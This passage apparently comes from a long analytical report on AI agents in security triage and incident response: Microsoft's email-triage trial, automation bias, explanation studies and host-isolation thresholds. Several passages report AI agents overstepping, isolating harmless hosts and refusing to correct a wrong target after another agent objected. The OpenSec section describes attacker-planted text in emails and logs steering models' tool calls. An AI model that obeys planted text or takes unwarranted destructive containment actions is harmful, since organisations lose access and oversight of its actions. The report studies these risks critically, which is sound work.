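Most of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent judged benign. To separate this effect from that of the verdicts and reasons, Bono repeated the calculation for the Blind group, which had the sorted queue but didn't know about the agent.

The best-known figure, 6.5, assumes a perfect agent. Bono calls the last row, which assumes 80% accuracy, "pessimistic", but Microsoft measures about that accuracy. For a queue like Microsoft's, where about 12% of emails are malicious, 5.0 is the more realistic estimate.

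All four figures have a more serious limitation. The formula for the analysts with the agent is

$$\text{malicious emails found per minute} = \frac{\pi\,\alpha}{\pi\,T_{\text{TP}} + (1-\pi)\,T_{\text{FP}}}$$

where *π* is the agent's precision, *α* is the share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm, and the two *T*s are the minutes they spend on correctly and wrongly flagged emails. The agent's recall doesn't appear in it. An agent that flagged only one in ten malicious emails would get the same score as one that flagged them all, provided its flags were equally precise, because the analysts would simply finish sooner.

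Microsoft's announcements omit the words "per minute". Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's early results. A later company post, *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), compares the agent with "human analysts working alone". The 6.5X figure can't be right for totals. The Control group found 79% of the malicious emails, so even an analyst who found all of them would have found only about 1.3 times as many.

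The agent greatly reduced false alarms. Without it, analysts marked as malicious 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, and their average precision was 42%. If they had reviewed only the emails flagged by an agent with 80% accuracy, their precision would have been 88%. F1 would have risen from 0.53 to 0.77, or to 0.93 with a perfect agent. Microsoft's claim of a 77% improvement in accuracy comes from the F1 score with a perfect agent.

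Nobody in the trial worked under the resolve-benign protocol. The Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono combined their answers on the flagged ones with the agent's verdicts on the others. An analyst whose daily queue is four-fifths malicious may start approving flags without checking them, and a session of about 50 minutes is too short to show whether this happens.

### What analysts did with false verdicts

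| Email and agent's verdict | Called malicious by the Aware group | Called malicious by the Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |

False "malicious" verdicts seem to have had little effect. The Aware group rejected nearly half of them, so its analysts weren't just rubber-stamping, or approving verdicts without checking. They also spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes in the Control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

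False "benign" verdicts raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%, an increase of 29 percentage points. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the margin of error is wide, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

The evidence that analysts resist false "malicious" verdicts is weaker. The difference of 6 points isn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 25 points. A rough comparison of the two effects, which treats each analyst's answers as independent, falls just short of statistical significance. Analysts therefore probably trust a false reassurance more than a false alarm.

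The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came sixth or later, after five mostly malicious emails and among others that were nearly all harmless, while in the Control group it could come anywhere. Tiredness or a long run of harmless emails could have made the Aware group less watchful even without the verdicts. The Blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown by type of error covers only the Aware and Control groups.

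Another explanation is that the pay scheme rewarded analysts for trusting the agent. Going by the rates in the table, the Control group averaged 15.7 points on the 20 emails that the agent had cleared, and the Aware group averaged 18.5. An analyst who accepted all 20 verdicts without opening any of the emails would have scored 19, and would also have gained from working faster.

The same arithmetic applies to an analyst who does open the email and finds it suspicious. Only 5% of the cleared emails were malicious, and unaided analysts wrongly suspected 35% of the harmless ones. A cleared email that such an analyst suspected was malicious only about 11% of the time. With four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, calling an email malicious gives the better expected score only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. Some of the 46% may therefore reflect sensible behaviour under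 the trial's rules.

The result is still worrying for a SOC. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as escalating needlessly, an 11% chance of an attack easily justifies escalating. A team that rewards analysts for the number of alerts they close may be teaching them to defer to the model, as the trial did.

### Whether to review the emails marked benign

Bono argues that analysts should not review the emails the agent has cleared, because they agree with the agent so often that the review takes a lot of time and offers little protection. The trial's rates can be used to test this argument.

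If 200 of 1,000 emails are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 200 emails, 160 of them malicious, and clears 800, 40 of them malicious. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts miss 12% of the 160, or about 19. If nobody reviews the cleared emails, the 40 malicious ones among them are missed too, for a total of about 59. If analysts review the cleared emails with the verdicts visible, they miss 46% of the 40, or about 18, for a total of about 38 (19.2 + 18.4).

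| Arrangement | Malicious emails missed (of 200) | Harmless emails called malicious (of 800) | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the cleared emails | 59 | 22 | about 10 hours |
| Analysts review them and see the verdicts | 38 | 128 | 34 hours |
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 36 | 285 | 38 hours |
| Analysts see verdicts on flagged emails only, and review the rest without them | 26 | 288 | about 42 hours |

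The 10 hours is approximate, because the average times per email give about 9 hours and the productivity factor of 3.1 implies about 11.

Reviewing the cleared emails with the verdicts visible prevents about 22 of the 59 misses, which is more than a minimal benefit. The review takes about 24 extra hours, or a little over an hour for each malicious email found, compared with about four minutes for each one in the flagged pile. It also adds 106 false alarms. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email would do. An hour of an analyst's time is easy to justify if the email would lead to a stolen administrator password, but hard to justify if a filter would have blocked the link anyway.

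Because analysts tend to agree with the agent, there is more reason to hide its verdicts from them than to abandon the review. In the last row, analysts judge the cleared emails as independently as the Control group did, and misses fall to 26. Compared with showing the verdicts, this prevents about 12 more misses but adds 160 false alarms and about eight hours of work. Ignoring the extra time, hiding the verdicts is the better choice if a miss is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

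Bono's case is much stronger for a team that is short of time. In 10 hours, analysts who review only the flagged emails would find about 141 malicious ones, while analysts without the agent would get through about a quarter of the queue and find roughly 43. Many teams cannot spend 34 hours on reported emails, and their realistic alternative to resolve-benign may be leaving most reports unread.

The value of a review also depends on how common attacks are. If only 12% of the emails were malicious, the agent would wrongly clear 24 malicious emails instead of 40, and analysts who saw the verdicts would need about two hours to find each missed attack. If the agent caught every attack, as it did on the original 93 emails, the review would find no missed attacks.

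The paper reports no significant difference in recall between the Control group and analysts under resolve-benign with the 80% agent. This may seem to contradict the table, where leaving the cleared emails unreviewed produces 23 more misses than working without the agent. But the paper's average recall figures are 79% and 70%, a gap of 9 points, or 18 emails in 200. (The 79% is slightly lower than the rates by type of email imply. It would put the number missed without the agent at 42 instead of 36.)

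After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the loss of recall at 4 points. The adjustment is surprisingly large, because the difference in experience between the groups would account for only about one point of the gap. The least experienced analysts had a recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, and they made up 31% of the Control group and 20% of the Aware group. The adjusted result is still consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8, so a trial of this size can't confirm the paper's statement that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs".

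The table relies on several assumptions:

- Analysts respond to real errors as they did to planted ones. The agent had classified the planted emails correctly before the trial changed its verdicts, so they may have been easier than the emails it really gets wrong. If people find those hard too, a review would catch fewer of them.
- The false reasons were as convincing as real ones. A reason borrowed from another email may be vaguer than one the agent writes for the email in question, and so less persuasive.
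- Analysts stay as alert in a long queue. The Control group's queues were 20% malicious, and people might be less careful with a pile that is only 5% malicious.
- The emails are representative. All the results come from the same 11 malicious emails, however many analysts judged them.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the product already used the resolve-benign protocol that the paper recommends. The paper does publish the unfavourable 46% with the favourable results, and it gives the formulas needed to check them. Its conclusion that the protocol "strikes an optimal balance" goes beyond the evidence, because it does not compare the protocol with a review that hides the verdicts or a review of only some of the cleared emails. Antipov's Russian trade article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026), instead emphasises that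 analysts missed nearly three times as many attacks when the AI had told them "safe".

Microsoft has since extended the agent beyond email and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. Its documentation lists dozens of cloud alerts and three identity alerts that the agent can now judge in a preview version, including one for accounts compromised by password guessing. As with emails, the agent closes any alert it considers a false alarm. By November 2026, Microsoft (2026) said the agent could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security product. The trial included no alerts about compromised accounts, and wrongly closing one of those is much more like missing a host than wrongly closing an email is.

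Analysts can correct the agent's email verdicts and approve a correction as a lesson for later cases. But they are unlikely to correct a false "benign" verdict if they never open the closed report.

### Explanations tested on people

The Aware group had access to the agent's reasons and still missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails. A different kind of explanation might work better. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four kinds on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. One kind, the what-if explanation, described how the recommendation would change if, for example, an address were not on a list of known threats.

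| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What-if explanation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The combined display did best, although it wasn't significantly better than the what-if explanation. Participants decided fastest with the written reason alone, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. With the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it and rarely looked at the details.

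These results come from only 96 decisions per kind of explanation, and Rajhans describes the resulting advice as preliminary. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four kinds is better than a verdict alone. The accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, and Rajhans doesn't report separately how people decided when the AI was wrong. A display could raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, and then do harm in the rare but most important cases when the AI is wrong.

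The trust score has a similar problem. The paper calls it "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. Rajhans rightly says designers should aim for appropriate trust instead of maximum trust. Yet the paper recommends giving junior analysts written reasons first and what-if explanations second, even though novices over-trusted written reasons.

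### Confidence displays tested in simulation

Confidence scores are another possible remedy, but analysts also have to weigh the consequences of each mistake. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing a calibrated probability, a warning when the model is uncertain and a recommendation based on those consequences.

They tested the idea in a simulation with no human participants. Two conventional classifiers, not language models, assigned a probability of attack to each record in a public set of network data. Three fixed rules stood in for analysts using three displays. The first escalated everything with a probability of at least 50%. The second represented an analyst who misreads raw confidence scores and escalates only at 70% or more. The third used calibrated probabilities and a cut-off of one eleventh, or about 9%, which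 follows from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule | Logistic regression: attacks missed | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: attacks missed | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at about 9%, after calibration | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

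The third rule misses far fewer attacks, mainly because it escalates far more alerts. A team could get much of the same effect by lowering the cut-off in its software, without showing analysts anything new. The extra warning to escalate uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 45% and 55%, has no effect in this test because the 9% cut-off already escalates them.

The simulation also gives little support to the claim that raw confidence scores are harmful. The second rule assumes that analysts would become stricter when shown these scores. With the random forest, this barely changed the number of missed attacks and made the total cost slightly lower than under the first rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study of how 25 students and 15 practitioners respond to the three displays.

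Microsoft's trial suggests that such a display would help only if the model could give each email its own probability and distinguish the malicious emails among those it cleared from the rest. The Aware group knew that a cleared email had a 5% chance of being malicious. At a cost ratio of ten to one, the cut-off is 9%, so the display would have recommended accepting every benign verdict. At twenty to one, the cut-off falls to 4.8%, and the display would have recommended escalating every cleared email.

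### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Researchers have studied automation bias for longer in medicine, where doctors also have to judge recommendations that are usually right. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

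The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sensibly suggests giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, but the Aware group in Microsoft's trial had accurate figures and still missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails. Knowing that 95% of benign verdicts are right doesn't help an analyst find the 5% that are wrong, and may make looking for them seem pointless.

More explanation doesn't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026) gives a possible reason. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. An analyst can easily check an explanation that points to a fake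 log-in page, but has to redo most of the investigation to check a statement that there was "no evidence of phishing".

A more direct remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* reports that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make a single decision. It also describes a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

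People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still change their minds for the worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers interpreted X-ray examinations, saw feedback from an AI and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks and readers differed, so deciding first may not be the reason.

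Whether the AI or the analyst gives the first opinion may also matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But that result is about average performance, and a SOC needs to know what happens when the AI wrongly classifies malicious activity as harmless.

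If analysts decided before seeing the agent's verdict, they would probably miss between 26 and 38 of the 1,000 emails, depending on how often they dropped a correct suspicion after seeing it. A team could get closer to 26 by escalating every email that analysts first marked malicious, but it would then have to accept most of the extra false alarms and would save no time compared with working without the agent. The method is therefore more practical for selected important items, such as alerts about administrators' accounts, than for a whole queue.

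The order of the queue also has to hide the verdict. If analysts know that flagged items come first, they can guess that the model cleared everything after them. Mixing some flagged items in with the cleared ones would prevent this and keep attacks common enough that analysts still expect them.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which remedy works. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several methods on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The method that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants thought a what-if method was more helpful. The security analysts in Rajhans's study also praised what-if explanations, which is a reason to test them on wrong verdicts before adopting them.

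More time would give analysts more opportunity to check a model's verdicts, but it might not make them rely on those verdicts less. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), some studies found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found that they relied on it less.

A security team can also use the model mainly to collect evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers information from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. Its designers chose this role after observing that analysts spent much of their time on repetitive searches. Even without an explicit verdict, the draft report can still bias analysts if it implies one. The designers briefed the analysts on the tool's limits and let them choose whether to use it, so comparing users with non-users would be less reliable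 than a randomised trial.

### A second model as the reviewer

A team without enough analysts might ask another language model to review the benign verdicts, but models can have the same weakness as people. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

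The false reassurances lowered the share of real flaws detected by the models by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. When given a note about a missing check, the models tended to look for the check and find it in the code, but they seldom questioned a note that the code was safe. The pattern held on average in a repeat with seven newer models from four companies.

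The same mechanism could explain the results of Microsoft's trial, but this is an inference because the trial didn't record how analysts checked each reason. The paper's sample explanation for a malicious verdict describes a fake DocuSign notification with a link to a suspicious domain, so an analyst knows what to open and check. Its sample explanation for a benign verdict is that the agent found no evidence of phishing.

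Telling the models to distrust reassurances didn't reliably help. The most promising instruction worked in the first experiment but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the experiment on new code. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, then give the results to the model that made the final verdict. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, without reducing it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

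AIDA's Adversary, the model that challenges the first verdict, follows a similar principle. In both designs, the reviewer needs something to check the claim against. Liu and Gao's models had the complete function, so they could check it for evidence that a statement was false. A model reviewing a host may have only the records that other models retrieved, as Elastic's Final Review agent does.

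## From a ranked list to isolated machines

When a host ranks high enough, responders can cut it off from the network, reset the accounts used on it, or leave both alone while they investigate. Security software can also take these steps automatically. A wrong verdict may stop people from working or leave an intruder in place.

Isolating a host blocks nearly all its network traffic but keeps its link to the security software, so responders can still examine it. Microsoft's Defender documentation describes two measures for accounts. Disabling a user suspends the account, while containing a user leaves the account active but blocks an intruder from using it on hosts that Defender protects.

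Responders often need to act on both the host and the account. A new password doesn't remove malware already running on a laptop, and isolating the laptop doesn't stop an intruder who has copied the password from logging in elsewhere, as happened with the 3CX employee's account. Resetting an account can also do damage, for example by stopping all the backups if a backup program uses that account on every server.

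### The isolation threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a host is compromised. Let *D* be the cost of isolating it if it is clean, and *L* the extra loss from leaving it connected if it is compromised. Isolating the host has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, and leaving it connected has an expected cost of *pL*. Isolation is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)D, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

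The threshold for dismissing an alert came from the same reasoning, but the harm from isolating a host, or from leaving it connected, differs from host to host. The figures below are invented. The central login server checks everyone's passwords, so isolating it would stop most employees from logging in. An intruder who controls it could take over their accounts.

| Host | *D* | *L* | Threshold | Expected cost of isolating at *p* = 10% | Expected cost of leaving it connected at *p* = 10% |
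|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Central login server | 50 | 200 | 20% | 45 | 20 |

At a probability of 10%, responders should isolate the laptop and leave the server connected while they investigate. A single threshold of 5% would isolate both, and one of 15% would isolate neither. Elastic suggests considering isolation at a score of 0.9, which is too high for either host with these costs, even if the score is calibrated.

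The formula counts *D* only when the host is clean, on the assumption that a compromised host has to go offline anyway. If isolating a compromised server at noon causes disruption that a repair at night would avoid, that disruption counts too. When the full *D* applies whether or not the host is compromised, the threshold becomes *D*/*L*, which is 25% for the server and still 2% for the laptop.

If the four hosts in the earlier example were all laptops, responders would isolate Hosts 1, 2 and 4 and leave Host 3, at 1.3%, connected. But if the starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, Host 4's probability would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%, and responders would leave that host connected too.

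The formula also treats each host separately. If 1,000 laptops each have a 3% chance of being compromised, isolating them all costs 970 and prevents an expected loss of 1,500. In practice, isolating every laptop in a company probably costs far more than 970 times as much as isolating one, so responders should treat isolating a large group as a single decision.

### Which host to act on first

The expected benefit of isolating a host is *pL* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The benefit is 44.9 for a laptop that is 90% likely to be compromised and 75 for the login server at 50%, so responders who can't isolate both at once should start with the server. The server comes first whenever its probability of compromise is above about 38%.

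A host's position in the network can also raise *L*. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) gives an example in which one machine connects two compromised parts of a network. The paper's system repairs that machine first to reduce the risk of further spread.

The order for investigating hosts can be different again. Once responders have isolated the laptop, which has a 90% chance of being compromised, the remaining expected cost is only 0.1, so investigating it further can save at most 0.1. If the server has a 15% chance of being compromised, they should leave it connected, at an expected cost of 30, and investigating it could save up to 30. A team with one free analyst should therefore isolate the laptop immediately and have the analyst examine the server, even though the laptop is six times as likely to be compromised.

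Responders may also be able to restrict a server without isolating it. The Microsoft post *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that fully isolating a domain controller, which handles log-ins on a Windows network, could disrupt the business. Defender therefore blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using.

Suppose such a restriction causes a loss of 5 if the login server is clean and prevents 80% of the loss if it is compromised. The restriction is then the best choice when the probability of compromise is between about 3% and 53%, and full isolation is better above that range. The same post describes how hosts that run Defender can block the network address of a machine like Host 4, which has no security software to isolate it.

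### Containing the wrong host

Elastic's guide *Isolate a host* warns that automatic isolation can disrupt legitimate users or critical business processes. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often language models make this kind of mistake. Four models, all since superseded, each handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker stole a password and moved through a network. The models could search logs, isolate hosts, block internet domains and reset accounts.

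| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of incidents with containment that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |

When the models acted, they all identified the real threat, but they often also contained something harmless. Each model made at least 45% of its containments before looking up trusted evidence about the target.

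Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint than the others, but the last column suggests that much of this was inaction. Every incident involved an attack, yet Claude contained nothing in 37.5% of them. When it did act, it made a wrong containment about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. The scoring gave one point for a correct containment and took off half a point for a wrong one, up to a limit, and it treated laptops and login servers the same.

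Text that an attacker had planted in emails and logs also influenced the models. When the planted text fitted the scenario, 15% to 25% of each model's cases included a tool call on a name that appeared only in that text. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how attackers could exploit automatic containment to make an organisation shut off its own access.

Isolating the wrong host can be worse than doing nothing. In a simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), one AI agent isolated a remote-login gateway. Another agent objected that process records showed the intruder on a different gateway, but the first refused to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong machine. In a real company, remote workers would have lost a working gateway while the intruder kept access to the other, at a cost of *D* + *L*.

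Defender tries to avoid wrong isolations by acting only on very confident verdicts from several kinds of model, including small language models. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of these verdicts at 99%, so about one in 100 automatic isolations would be of a clean device. It gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how many compromised devices stay connected. People can still isolate devices that the software doesn't, so for the software *L* is only the damage an intruder does before somebody looks. A cut-off this strict may therefore be reasonable even for a laptop with a 2% threshold.

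That damage can still be large if nobody looks for hours. At QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first detection, and Microsoft reports no further malicious activity. Automatic isolation currently covers only workstations and ends after a set time, and both limits keep *D* low. The time limit also creates the risk that a compromised host gets its connection back before anyone has examined it.

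### An agent that asked about a test

Query's *120 alerts. One overnight pass. Five confirmed threats* (2026) describes an AI agent that recommended isolation but left the decision to people. Query sells the agent, and its case report is the only source for what happened.

On 17 March 2026, the agent examined more than 120 Defender alerts from the previous 24 hours, covering over 50 workstations and one server in Amazon's cloud. Defender had labeled every alert as a type it couldn't investigate automatically. The agent checked the month's Defender alerts, found the same label on about 88% of them, and did not treat it as evidence of an attack.

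The agent then grouped a week of alerts by user and found five users whose alerts covered at least three stages of an attack. Each had an unfamiliar log-in followed by other suspicious activity, such as changes that would let an intruder back in. The agent put their five workstations in its top tier and separately flagged the cloud server, which showed a similar pattern. It also closed about 45 alerts that showed only one kind of activity. The whole investigation took 20 queries and 23 minutes.

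The agent recommended escalating the incident at critical severity, with medium confidence. It first told responders to find out within an hour whether the company was running an authorised test, in which security staff or contractors imitate an attack. Responders were to isolate the six machines and reset the accounts of ten users only if there was no such test.

A security test that the company had ordered could have produced every pattern the agent found. More searches of the same alerts wouldn't have ruled this out, because the agent couldn't see the calendar of planned tests, the text of the commands or the details of the log-ins. By asking first, the agent avoided the risk of cutting off employees and a cloud server over what might have been a test.

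Asking the question also carried a risk, because it would have given a real intruder up to another hour. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a real attack and an hour's delay causes a tenth of the loss *L* in the earlier table. For a laptop, the expected loss is 2.5 from waiting and 0.5 from isolating it immediately. For the login server, it is 10 from waiting and 25 from isolating. On those figures, responders should isolate the workstations while they wait for an answer, but should not touch an important server until they have one. The alerts went back a week, though, so one more hour may have done less harm than this assumes.

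Query estimates that a wrong decision in either direction would have taken 40 to 80 person-hours. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold for isolation would be 50%. But the estimate counts only staff time, and an intruder with five workstations and a cloud server could do much more damage than that.

A "yes" would also have needed checking, since a test might cover the workstations but not the cloud server. Query doesn't report what the staff answered, so the "confirmed threats" in its title may have been part of a test, and we can't tell from this case whether the agent's ranking was right.

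### Response planning with abstention

Query's agent abstained from a final verdict because it lacked a particular piece of evidence. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) proposes a numerical rule for when a system should abstain from an action.

At each stage of an incident, a language model proposes several actions, such as isolating a database server or blocking an address. It then predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. If the predictions agree closely enough, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and gets feedback, either by trying the most promising action in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or by asking an expert. The system then adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes new actions.

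The system measures agreement with

$$\lambda = \exp\Big(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar{T})^2\Big)$$

where *N* is the number of proposed actions, *T* with an index is the predicted remaining time after each one, *T* with a bar is their average, and *β* sets how strongly disagreement counts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. In the experiments, *N* was 3, *β* was 0.9, and the system abstained if *λ* was 0.9 or lower.

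This is very strict. The paper's example of similar predictions (10, 12 and 11) gives 0.55, so the system would abstain. Even 10, 10 and 11 gives only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be identical for the system not to abstain.

Agreement among the predicted recovery times doesn't prove that an action is right. A model that identifies the wrong host with high confidence may predict the same recovery time for three useless actions. Organisations can add fixed constraints to the check, such as keeping a service available to customers, but the formula above contains none.

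The paper's guarantee concerns hallucinated actions, which it defines as actions that don't reduce the expected time to recovery. The researchers collected 100 sets of proposals from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action, and calculated *λ* for each. They then set the cut-off high enough that

$$P(\text{system acts} \mid \text{chosen action is hallucinated}) \le 0.05$$

The bound holds if the 100 sets and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. A new kind of attack could break that assumption, and so could the feedback, because it changes the prompt for the model's next proposals. The system also keeps trying until a set passes, which gives hallucinated actions more than one chance to get through.

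The bound limits the share of hallucinated actions that pass to 5% on average, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of the accepted actions are useful. Suppose 30 of 100 choices are hallucinated, so that at most 1.5 of them pass on average. If 60 useful actions also pass, up to about 2% of the accepted actions are hallucinated. If only six useful actions pass, up to 20% are hallucinated.

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. It took 12.02 actions on average to recover, 26% fewer than the 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models from 2025. The paper reports reductions of up to 30%. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The system made 2.24 feedback requests on average, about half of them unnecessary.

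A widely reported 22% improvement comes from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, in which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu present a separate method without abstention. Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* reports an improvement of up to 22% over the best frontier model tested. The paper's averages show a 22% improvement over OpenAI's o3, but only 17% over Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.46 compared with 16.21).

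None of these percentages measures hours saved. The abstention study counts actions, so isolating the login server counts the same as isolating a laptop, regardless of how much disruption each causes. Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should check the suggestions against the evidence, and that fully autonomous incident response is unrealistic in the next few years.

Checking can also take longer than an urgent isolation allows. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) tested a related system that takes no action if every proposal fails in the digital twin. The system recovered the network in 86% to 90% of trials, compared with 60% to 72% for the best of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The study also used the digital twin to determine whether a recovery had succeeded, which favours a system that tries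 its plans there first. Planning took 80 to 107 minutes on average, so responders would do better to isolate a suspect laptop first and then use such a system to plan the repair.
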